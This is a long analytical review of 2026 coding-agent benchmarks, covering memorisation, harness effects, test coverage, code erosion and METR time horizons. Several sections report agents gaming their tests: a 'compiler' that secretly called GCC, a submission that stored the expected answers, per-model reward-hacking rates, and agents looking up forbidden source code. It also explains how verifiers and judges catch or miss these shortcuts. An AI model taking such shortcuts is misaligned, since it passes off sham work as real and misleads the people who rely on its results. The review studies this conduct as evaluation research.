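Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. But a model that can't recite gotree's code may still remember how the program is organised or what it prints in unusual cases, and this kind of screen can miss that. Epoch AI accepts that memory may have contributed, though it expects the agents' ability to rebuild programs to carry over to code the models have never seen.

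A model cannot directly copy a program's original code when it has to rebuild the program in a different language. According to the paper that Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, which was originally written in Go, in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400. They could still have translated the original code from memory, as Lattner believes Claude did with parts of GCC and LLVM when it wrote a C compiler in Rust.

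Using Ada on the leaderboard makes copying even harder, because models have less published Ada code to learn from. For the same reason, they are probably worse at writing Ada. If a model does better in Go than in Ada, the difference could come from remembered code or from more practice with Go.

To test the effect of language, Yang and colleagues reran ProgramBench and banned agents from using the original program's language. If the models had relied mainly on memorised code, all of them should have done worse. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models scored about the same.

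The improvement may have come from the ban pushing agents towards languages they handle well. Python's share of the solutions rose from 36% to 51%, and Yang told Snorkel AI that GPT models strongly favour Python and don't seem to perform worse as a result. The Claude models' losses are harder to interpret. The ban may have kept them from using code they remembered, or it may have forced them to use a language less suited to the program.

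The experiment is also less sensitive than it appears, because across the nine models, agents had already chosen a different language in half of the original runs. The ban forced a change only in the other half, so if memory raised scores by ten points in those runs, the overall average would fall by only five.

Contamination will get worse as the benchmarks age, because companies can train models on the published tasks. Epoch AI has released 22 of MirrorCode's programs with their tests and keeps the other three private. ProgramBench's defence is that its largely automatic method makes it easy to add new programs. Yang and colleagues point out that the same method can also produce training tasks. A company could therefore use it to improve its models at this particular kind of work.

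METR has had trouble using MirrorCode to measure time horizons. It needed longer tasks, and MirrorCode has plenty. But a METR researcher wrote that the tasks turned out to be less representative of those already in METR's collection, and that models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark while it was still in development. If METR added MirrorCode to its existing tasks, a jump in the measured time horizon could come from better models or just from the change in the kind of work. An agent rebuilding gotree can settle any question about what the program should do by running a command, which engineers on most projects can't do.

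## Benchmarks made of products, ports and performance tasks

Other benchmarks from 2026 include projects where the agent has no original program to consult, or where copying one is only part of the job. SWE-Marathon combines ports, web products, machine learning and code that must run very fast. FrontierSWE adds scientific computing and AI research. In ViBench 2.0, agents build web products by following a series of requests, as they would for a customer.

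### SWE-Marathon's twenty tasks

In a 2026 conference talk, Desai described SWE-Marathon as an attempt to turn AI companies' case studies into tests that other people can repeat. Two of its tasks, writing a C compiler in Rust and rebuilding Next.js on Vite, follow the projects by Carlini and Cloudflare, and the rest vary widely.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Example | Needed to pass the example |
|---|---|---|---|
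| Ports and copies of existing software | 8 | Rewrite Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, in Rust | At least 3,000 tests pass and none fail |
| Web products | 5 | Build a chat service like Slack | 143 automatic checks and a trial in a browser |
| Machine learning | 5 | Train a small language model to follow instructions better | Raise its score on a standard test from about 26% to 45% |
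| Optimisation | 2 | Arrange a program's instructions by hand for an unusual processor | Correct output in under 1,250 clock cycles |

The browser trial catches faults that ordinary tests miss. A second agent opens the finished product, tries to sign up, create a channel and post a message, and records what happens. In one run, the chat service passed all the automatic checks, but users could not get past the registration window. The final score is the lower of the automatic and browser results, so the run failed.

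Eleven people wrote the 20 tasks. Each author supplied the instructions, the hidden tests and a working solution written by a person. Desai and colleagues then put every task through several checks:

- The human solution had to pass, and an agent that did nothing had to fail.
- Leading agents tried the task, usually three times, and reviewers read the logs to see whether failures came from the agent or from a fault such as an ambiguous instruction or missing software.
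- Another agent looked for ways to pass without doing the work. The team found and closed 12 such loopholes before release.

These checks deal with much of what went wrong with SWE-bench, where some tests rejected correct solutions. But the person who wrote the solution also knew the tests, so its success doesn't prove that someone who hasn't seen them could work out everything they require from the instructions alone.

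The main experiment tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. Agents had 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task. No combination reached 30% pass@1. In the talk, Desai said the top score was 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and that GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 12%.

Each of those scores comes from 100 runs, five on each of 20 tasks. The 26% has a standard error of at most about 4 points as a measure of performance on these tasks, but it is a much less precise estimate of performance on other projects of the same kind. If the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, repeating each task would add no information about other projects, and the standard error would be about 10 points.

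The 26% is best read as a mid-2026 result, because the public leaderboard has changed since the talk and the companies have released stronger models than the ones in the paper.

### The compiler task from start to finish

In the compiler task, the agent must write a C compiler in Rust for ordinary x86 processors. It receives three test suites containing about 780 programs and can run them as often as it likes. The compiler may use GCC to assemble and link its output, but not to compile any C.

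When the agent submits, the verifier adds a fourth suite that the agent has never seen, which makes up about 13% of the 896 test programs. The verifier checks that each program behaves as it does when GCC compiles it. It also tracks which other programs the compiler starts, because one Gemini agent wrote a "compiler" that secretly passed the work to GCC. A single mismatch gives a score of zero.

That rule is severe. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote near the end of its time that 778 of the 780 visible tests passed, submitted anyway, and scored zero. Carlini's compiler could build Linux, but it would also have scored zero because it passed only 99% of the tests in most suites.

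| | Carlini's project | SWE-Marathon's compiler task |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 in parallel | One |
| Time | Two weeks | At most 10 hours |
| Tests | Carlini added more as problems appeared | Fixed in advance |
| Processors | x86, ARM and RISC-V | x86 |
| Assembler and linker | Agents began their own late in the project | GCC's |
| Goal | Build Linux | Match GCC on 896 programs |
| Help when stuck | Carlini changed the harness | None |

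SWE-Marathon leaves out the assembler and linker, which were among the weakest parts of Carlini's compiler, but it requires the rest to be perfect and allows far less time. It also gives every model the same conditions, which means that nobody can step in, as Carlini did over the Linux kernel, and an agent that gets stuck fails.

Desai and colleagues sorted 70 failed runs of the compiler task by main cause. Thirty ran out of time, 19 tried to cheat, 15 submitted code that did not work, 4 stopped early and 2 checked their work badly. These counts can't be turned into a success rate, because the main experiment had only 65 runs of each task and some of the 70 failures must therefore come from other runs.

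The large number of timeouts suggests that a longer limit might raise the score. The agents were also at a disadvantage because the harness did not tell them how long they had, and an engineer would plan a compiler differently with two hours than with ten.

### Why the runs failed

The wider failure analysis covers ten of the 20 tasks and none of the web products. GPT-5.5 labelled 746 failed runs based on their logs. Desai and colleagues excluded 220 of these because the harness or environment had crashed or the evidence was unclear, which left 526.

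| Main cause of failure | Share of 526 runs |
|---|---|
| The code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work badly | 4.0% |

The shares depend partly on the sorting rules. Each run was assigned one main cause, and when several applied, a fixed priority order determined which one counted. Reward hacking came first and timeouts last, so a run in which the model tried to cheat and then ran out of time counts only as reward hacking. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and nobody checked its labels against another model's.

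Bad checking was rarely the main cause of failure, but GPT-5.5 found some sign of it in 524 of the 526 failures (99.6%). Desai and colleagues infer that better testing by the agents could plausibly have exposed most of the faults before submission. In a task about WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its own test program, which recorded 34,212 passes and no failures, so the agent submitted its work. The official tests included invalid programs that the software was supposed to reject, but the agent's test program had been accepting them. The C compiler written by Carlini's agents had a similar weakness with faulty programs.

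The 99.6% figure is less informative than it looks, because an agent that submits faulty code has almost by definition missed the fault in its own tests. A label that applies to nearly every failure also can't explain why one run failed differently from another. To show that weak checking causes failure, the researchers would need to know how often it appears in successful runs, or make agents test more thoroughly and see whether their scores rise.

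A more useful warning sign in the logs is an agent repeating exactly the same action many times in a row, which one agent did 877 times. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% among runs with the least repetition and 3.2% among those with the most. The repetition may be a symptom of being stuck rather than the cause of failure, but a harness could detect it while the agent is still working and start a fresh session.

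### How much the harness changes

SWE-Marathon ran several models in two harnesses: the model maker's own product and a simple open-source one called Terminus 2. The typical GPT-5.5 run used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. A token count is therefore a poor measure of how much work a model did unless the harness is the same.

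The harness also affected how agents behaved. In Terminus 2, 32% of the agents' tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex.

Runs that used more tokens did not pass more often. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs of each task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. With about 260 runs in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so the result doesn't show that long runs do worse. It also doesn't show that allowing more tokens is useless, because an agent that solves a problem quickly stops, while one that is stuck keeps using tokens, and this would hide any benefit of the extra tokens.

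*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of smaller projects, provides the clearest figures on how the harness affects scores. Agents get a written specification and an empty folder and must produce a complete program, such as a command-line toolkit or a program that reads a data format. There are 17 tasks, and an agent has to pass every hidden test. Four models attempted the tasks both in their makers' own harnesses and in OpenCode, which works with many companies' models.

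| Model | Solved in the maker's harness | Solved in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 9 |

A difference of three tasks out of 17 is about 18 percentage points, enough to change the order of the models. Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by two tasks when both run in OpenCode, but loses by four when each runs in its maker's harness. The four models together solved 45 tasks in their makers' harnesses and 41 in OpenCode, so neither kind of harness is generally better.

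However, each figure comes from one run per task, and luck may explain much of the variation. GPT-6 Astra's two sets of runs differed on five tasks, and Codex did better on four of them. Five tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly three times in eight. GPT-6 Astra also passed at least 98% of the hidden tests on each of the five tasks it failed in OpenCode. Because one missed test fails a whole project, a small difference between harnesses, or between two runs in the same harness, can change the score a lot.

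### FrontierSWE and the trouble with averages

FrontierSWE allows 20 hours per task. The original version, from April 2026, had 17 tasks chosen by experts in various fields. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the second version, which came out in September and has 34 tasks. These include rewriting Git in the language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a model to forecast the weather.

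All models run in the benchmark's own minimal harness at their highest reasoning effort, so differences between harnesses don't affect the comparison. Each model tries every task five times, so a full test can take up to 3,400 hours of agent time.

Unlike SWE-Marathon, FrontierSWE gives partial credit. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 100%, and the main figure is the average over five attempts at each task. Partial credit separates models that would all get zero under a pass/fail rule, but an average of 50% could mean that a model finished half the tasks or got halfway through all of them.

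The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five attempts, which bear more directly on Carlini's question. Suppose one model scores 90, 60, 50, 50 and 0 on a task, and another scores 50 every time. Both average 50. Nobody should depend on the first model yet, because it sometimes scores 0, but its best attempt suggests what later models may do routinely.

Scores from the two versions of FrontierSWE can't be compared, because the mix of tasks changed. If a model averaged 40% on 17 tasks and 20% on 17 harder ones, adding the harder ones would lower its score to 30% without any change in the model. Someone would have to run the same models on both versions to work out how scores on one correspond to scores on the other.

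*Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps in which the agent has to keep building on its own earlier code. Agents get 10 to 60 hours per task.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making software faster | 18 | 45.8% | 5.6% |
| Adding features | 18 | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Upgrading to a new version | 20 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Migrating to different technology | 13 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
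| All tasks | 69 | 17.8% | 6.9% |

Fable 5.1's overall success rate is more than twice GPT-6 Astra's, but nearly all of that lead comes from the optimisation tasks, which involve making software faster. The percentages correspond to four attempts per task, so Fable 5.1 succeeded in 49 of 276 runs, and 33 of those successes were on the 18 optimisation tasks. On the other 51 tasks, the two models did about equally well, with Fable 5.1 succeeding 7.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 7.4%.

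One possible reason is that an agent can easily measure speed for itself. It makes a change, times the program and keeps the change if the program runs faster. GPT-5.5 worked this way in a SWE-Marathon task that involves moving a robot-control model from one machine-learning library to another, and cut the time per calculation from 65.88 to 6.08 milliseconds. But easy measurement can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra did no better on optimisation than on adding features.

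### ViBench 2.0: products built one request at a time

People who pay for software rarely describe all of it at the start. They ask for a first version, try it and ask for changes. Replit runs a platform where people build software this way by giving requests to an agent. Replit uses a benchmark called ViBench to choose the platform's models.

The original ViBench was becoming too easy. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 87.8% of its tasks and GPT-5.5 had passed 86.5%, according to *Vibe Check* by Georgian, an investment firm that helped create the benchmark. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a harder version with 17 web products modelled on widely used software. The products grow through 241 feature requests, about 14 each, and are tested only when they are finished. An agent that controls a browser then follows 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product, and a product passes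 only if all its plans succeed.

Testing only at the end makes old features count as much as new ones. Suppose an agent is asked to add discount codes to an online shop, and later to let customers pay in several currencies. If the second change makes the shop miscalculate discounts, the finished shop fails the tests, even though each feature worked when the agent added it.

Nine models took the test. The three strongest passed up to 98% of the test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No model with open weights produced a fully working product.

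Most of the gap between 98% and 65% comes from requiring every plan to succeed. If each of 32 plans had an independent 98% chance of success, all of them would succeed about 52% of the time (0.98^32). The actual figure of 65% is higher, which suggests that failures tend to occur together. For instance, a broken login page would cause every plan that needs an account to fail in one product, without affecting other products.

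The 65% and 98% figures are each the highest among three models, and they may come from different models. The comparison still holds because the model that finished 65% of its products passed at most 98% of the plans. If its failures had been independent, it would have finished at most 52% of its products.

The figures suggest some clustering but don't prove it. The 98% is probably rounded, and a true rate of 98.4% would raise the prediction to 60%. The number of builds also matters. If the true rate were 52%, one build of each product would give a rate of 65% or more by chance about one time in five. With five builds of each, this would happen less than 2% of the time, if the builds were independent.

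These figures do rule out extreme clustering. If all the failed plans belonged to a few completely broken products, about 98% of builds would be clean. The actual share is 65%, which is much closer to what scattered failures would produce. Assuming both figures belong to one model, the average build has 0.64 failed plans. Since 35% of builds have at least one, a faulty build fails just under two of its 32 plans on average. Most faulty builds probably work for most purposes, but not for a customer who needs the broken feature.

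On other benchmarks too, models often do most of the work but fall short of full success. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests the parts of web applications that users see, five models had an average task score of 88%, but only 52% of their applications counted as successful. In *Zero2Repo*, 95 of the 121 failed runs that went through full testing passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. Another 51 failed runs never reached full testing, mostly because the agent ran out of time or ended without submitting anything, so not every zero on that benchmark is a near miss.

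The strict rule also makes the score very sensitive to mistakes by the browser agent. If it wrongly failed 1% of plans, a model that built every product perfectly would score about 72% (0.99^32). Catasta says Replit validated the grading procedure for this reason. Replit has a commercial interest in showing that agents can build products, but it also relies on the benchmark to choose models, so inflated scores would hurt its own service. Replit keeps nine of the products private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on them.

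The all-or-nothing rule can make steady progress look sudden. Across three releases of one family of models, pass@1 on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of each build fell by more than half. With 32 independent plans per product, a model that passes 89.6% of the plans would finish 3% of its products, and one that passes 98% would finish about 53%. A gain of just over eight percentage points on individual plans would therefore be enough to explain the fifty-point rise in finished products. That gain is still large, because it would cut the share of plans that fail from about one in ten to one in fifty.

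## Whether passing the tests means the software works

All of these benchmarks count the tests a program passes. The tests cover only a sample of what people might do with the program, and on a long project an agent has hours to fit its code to them. The same score can therefore be weaker evidence of working software on a large project than on a small one.

### Why long projects strain their tests

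No test suite can check everything a program does. A command-line tool with 20 on/off options has 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. Twenty tests can check each option alone, and another 190 can check every pair. But 770 tests, the median for a ProgramBench program, would cover fewer than one combination in a thousand. As Yang and colleagues point out, a program that fails their tests is definitely wrong, but one that passes may still differ from the original on other inputs. It could also be far slower or use more memory, since the tests don't measure either.

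Long runs make this worse because an agent that runs the same tests hundreds of times and keeps the highest-scoring version will also keep one that scores well for the wrong reason. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of containing a shortcut that scores higher on the visible tests than code without one. The chance of finding at least one such shortcut is about 10% after 10 versions and 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99^100).

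### SpecBench's two sets of tests

In May 2026, researchers at the company Weco AI released *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures the problem directly. They had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a parser for the data format JSON to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time, any number of times. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine the features as a user would.

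For a database, one visible test might check that it can join a table of employees to a table of departments, and another that it can group rows. A held-out test might check that it can find every department whose average salary is above a certain level, which requires joining, grouping and filtering in a single query.

The researchers subtract the percentage of held-out tests a program passes from the percentage of visible tests it passes. The difference should be zero for a correct program, because the specification requires the features to work together and a reference solution passes both sets.

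Across about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. Their held-out scores varied much more, and stronger models generally had smaller gaps. The gap also grew with the size of the program, measured by the length of the reference solution. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28, without naming a percentile):

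gap at L lines = gap at L₀ lines + 27 × log₁₀(L / L₀)

Suppose an agent passes every visible test on two of the tasks, a program that searches text for patterns (5,000 lines) and a C compiler (50,000 lines). Suppose also that the 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores is 15 points at 5,000 lines. A run with that gap would fail about 19 of the search program's 125 held-out tests. At 50,000 lines the gap would be 42 points, so the compiler would fail about 126 of its 299 held-out tests.

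The 15-point figure is an assumption, but the measured extremes are just as far apart. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

The trend is a useful warning, but it predicts individual projects poorly (R² = 0.21), and test density and programming language also change with size. Small tasks have 53 visible tests on average and large ones have 54, so the small programs get about ten tests per thousand lines and the large ones just over one. Most of the small tasks are in Python, while the largest are in C or Go. A team that wrote tests in proportion to its code might see the gap grow more slowly.

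### Stored answers and disconnected features

One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out scores came from a Codex agent that was supposed to write a compiler. Its 2,900-line submission stored the expected answers to the visible test programs and returned them without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure running the agent selected the version with stored answers because it scored higher on the visible tests.

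Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. That database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", though they accept that the database was not a deliberate hack.

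The name is misleading, because an honest but unfinished attempt will usually have a gap too, since combinations of features are harder to get right. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points, while a program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero. The gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not of dishonesty.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. The compiler's gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for compilers that agents wrote for SpecBench under one of the search procedures. Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, a weakness outsiders had already noticed.

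Making the visible tests more thorough had mixed results. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. An agent can learn from better tests that something is wrong, but it still has to be able to fix the problem.

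Longer searches didn't close the typical gap either, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier experiment by the same group found a clearer trend. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether each piece also sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks where the piece was measured as faster but training was not rose from 26.4% after 10 rounds to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases may have a harmless explanation, since speeding up a minor step can have too little effect on the whole to measure.

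### How often agents take shortcuts

Desai and colleagues looked for reward hacking in the logs of SWE-Marathon's 1,300 runs. A language model read each log and the submitted code, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had tried something suspicious, such as probing the verifier, and 0.85 meant that it had submitted work containing a deliberate shortcut around the tests. By this standard, agents attempted reward hacking in 13.8% of runs and submitted a shortcut in 10.2%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 submitted shortcuts that the audit identified, so none earned credit.

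| Model | Runs | Attempted a shortcut | Submitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0% |

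The models differed in how often they tried shortcuts and how often they abandoned them. GPT-5.5 submitted 52 of its 57 attempted shortcuts, while Opus 4.8 submitted only one of nine. Opus 4.8 also had the best score on the benchmark, so its low rate doesn't suggest that it was unable to cheat. The harness probably matters too, since reward hacking caused a much larger share of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2 than in Codex.

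Shortcuts were tempting partly because they used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. On 15 of the 20 tasks, at least one agent tried a shortcut.

Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the audit can find only shortcuts that leave a trace in the log or set off one of the verifier's alarms. It misses cases where an agent quietly adjusts its code to suit the visible tests, and nobody has measured how many of these there were.

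This also limits what the zero successes can show. A shortcut that got past both the verifier and the auditing model would count as a legitimate pass. The result is therefore good evidence that the defences work against recognisable shortcuts, but no evidence about shortcuts that neither check would detect.

The rates are lower bounds only if the auditing model rarely flags an honest agent wrongly, and an experiment on ProgramBench gives some reason to doubt that it does so rarely. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to look up the original program's source code. Nine language-model judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then reviewed every run. The researchers flagged a task when at least five judges marked a violation.

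The judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most violations involved looking up source code. But the judges disagreed on 16% to 57% of tasks, depending on the model. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of third-party libraries that the program depended on, and the judges ruled this cheating by five votes to four.

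Much of this disagreement comes from an unclear rule, and judges might agree more often about whether a model tried to fool a verifier. Yang and colleagues concluded that they couldn't police internet use reliably, so they blocked it for the main benchmark.

Opus 4.6's 21% is far above the rates for later Opus models in SWE-Marathon, but the figures cover different models and different violations (looking up forbidden code versus getting around a verifier). A model's record on one benchmark is therefore a weak guide to how often it will break the rules on another.

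### How agents organise their code

A program can pass every test without exploiting flaws in the tests and still be hard to change. Lattner criticized parts of the C compiler for this kind of problem, and two benchmarks have since measured code structure across many programs.

Yang and colleagues compared 207 ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests with the original programs. The agents' programs had a median of three files, against 15 in the originals, and usually kept all or most of the code in one folder. Solutions from the four models examined most closely had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were 8% to 62% longer on average.

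The agents' programs were also much shorter, with a median of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068. Some of the difference may come from concise code or from the agents' preference for Python, which needs fewer lines than C. Some may come from missing features, since many of these programs failed some of the tests. A small program in a single file isn't necessarily bad, but problems are more likely to appear when someone has to extend it.

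Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, test this by making agents extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. It searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns.
2. It also handles JavaScript and C++.
3. It finds code by its structure.
4. It can apply more complex rules and fix what it finds automatically.
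5. It adds Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives only the new specification and its existing code, without the earlier conversation or any of the tests.

The agent solves a checkpoint if its program passes all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of 15 models, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. If the tests from earlier checkpoints didn't count, GPT-5.5 would have solved 55. In the 26 additional checkpoints, the new features worked but something older did not, either because the agent had just broken it or because it had never worked.

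### Measuring erosion

SlopCodeBench has two measures of structure. **Verbosity** is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. **Erosion** is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, and each simple "if" adds one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity over 10.

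Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, for a total of 160. The program also has one function with a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, whose mass is 20 × 8 = 160. Erosion is 160/320, or 50%. If the agent adds the next feature by putting more branches into the large function, its complexity might reach 40 and its length 144 lines. Its mass would then be 40 × 12 = 480, and erosion would rise to 480/640, or 75%.

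Agents often did something similar. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of all runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects written mainly by people, and erosion rose over time in 53% of them.

| Code written by | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
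| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 9.2% | 21% | 21% |
| Human projects, on average | Not tested | 34% | 19% |

The comparison with human projects is rough, because agents wrote new programs under instructions that didn't mention quality, while many of the human projects had been maintained for years. The verbosity score may also be biased against agents, because the researchers based the 137 patterns partly on habits they had seen in agents' code.

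As models got better, the structure of their code improved across the three GPT models in the table but got slightly worse across the three Claude models. The GPT improvement may not mean the code is better structured, because a developer can train a model to do well on measures of structure just as it can on tests. Orlanski reports in *gpt 5 4 oddities* that GPT-5.4 wrote much shorter functions than its predecessor but more than twice as many trivial ones that do little except call another function. He suspects that OpenAI trained the model in response to complaints about messy code and that the model overcorrected.

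These scores are from the first half of 2026, and companies have since released stronger models. In November, *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler, 2026) reported that agents were writing better code in newer tests, but that in 73% to 100% of solutions they still wrote their own versions of functions that existing libraries provided.

### Whether structure matters if the program works

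One could argue that erosion is a cosmetic problem, because users need a program that behaves correctly and most of them never see its code. If agents do all the maintenance, the code doesn't have to suit human readers either. An agent can also replace a bad program cheaply, as when Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree for $251.

This is a reasonable position for a program that nobody needs to change. For other programs, it depends on whether agents can keep working with messy code. Sebastian (2026), whose job includes finding ways to measure code quality, argues in *If coding is solved, what now?* that they can't. The evidence from several cases is mixed.

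Carlini's compiler is an ambiguous case. Poor structure could explain why new features kept breaking old ones, but Regehr showed with 11 small fixes that the code could still be repaired.

HumanLayer, a software company, ran an experiment in which unattended agents made a codebase unmaintainable, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*. This is the most direct example of a codebase's structure stopping progress, but it is a single case, and HumanLayer's business depends on the argument that agents shouldn't work unattended.

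In **SlopCodeBench**, agents passed all the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of last checkpoints, and the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. Messier code may have caused these changes, but later checkpoints could also be harder, and agents have more to read as a program grows.

The experiment with different instructions helps separate these explanations. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits, erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But the agent solved fewer checkpoints, 18 instead of 29. It should have solved more if messy code had been the main obstacle. A difference of that size could be chance, but two other models given the same instructions didn't improve either. The instructions may have distracted the agents from getting the features right, which would hide some of the benefit of cleaner code. Even so, the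 results are evidence that erosion wasn't the main obstacle for these agents over three to eight checkpoints, though they are weaker evidence about projects with hundreds of changes.

A better experiment would start from two programs that behave identically, one tidy and one eroded, and ask the same agent to add the same features to both. Any difference in success or cost would come from the structure. Orlanski and colleagues changed the instructions, which affected both the features and the structure.

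The case for good structure is much stronger where people still have to review and maintain the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because of its quality, its formatting or a lack of tests. Newer agents have not closed the gap between working and acceptable code. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, using standards the maintainers set. On the benchmark's second version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November 2026.

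## How long a first success takes to become reliable

Carlini tested models on work they could barely do so that people could prepare for models that do it reliably. How useful these tests are depends on how much time people have to prepare. METR has the best data on this, because since 2025 it has estimated the length of tasks each new model can complete at a given success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

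A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not the time the agent spends. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Their shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. The calculation has three steps:

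1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Successes in 40, 60 and 90 minutes make a 60-minute task, because 40 × 60 × 90 = 60³.
2. An agent attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

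The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, rearranges this to give the horizon at any success rate:

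horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). The shallower the curve, the further this falls below the 50% horizon.

In the 2025 results, the 50% horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but had doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. This is the best general evidence for Carlini's premise, because it means that models went from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time.

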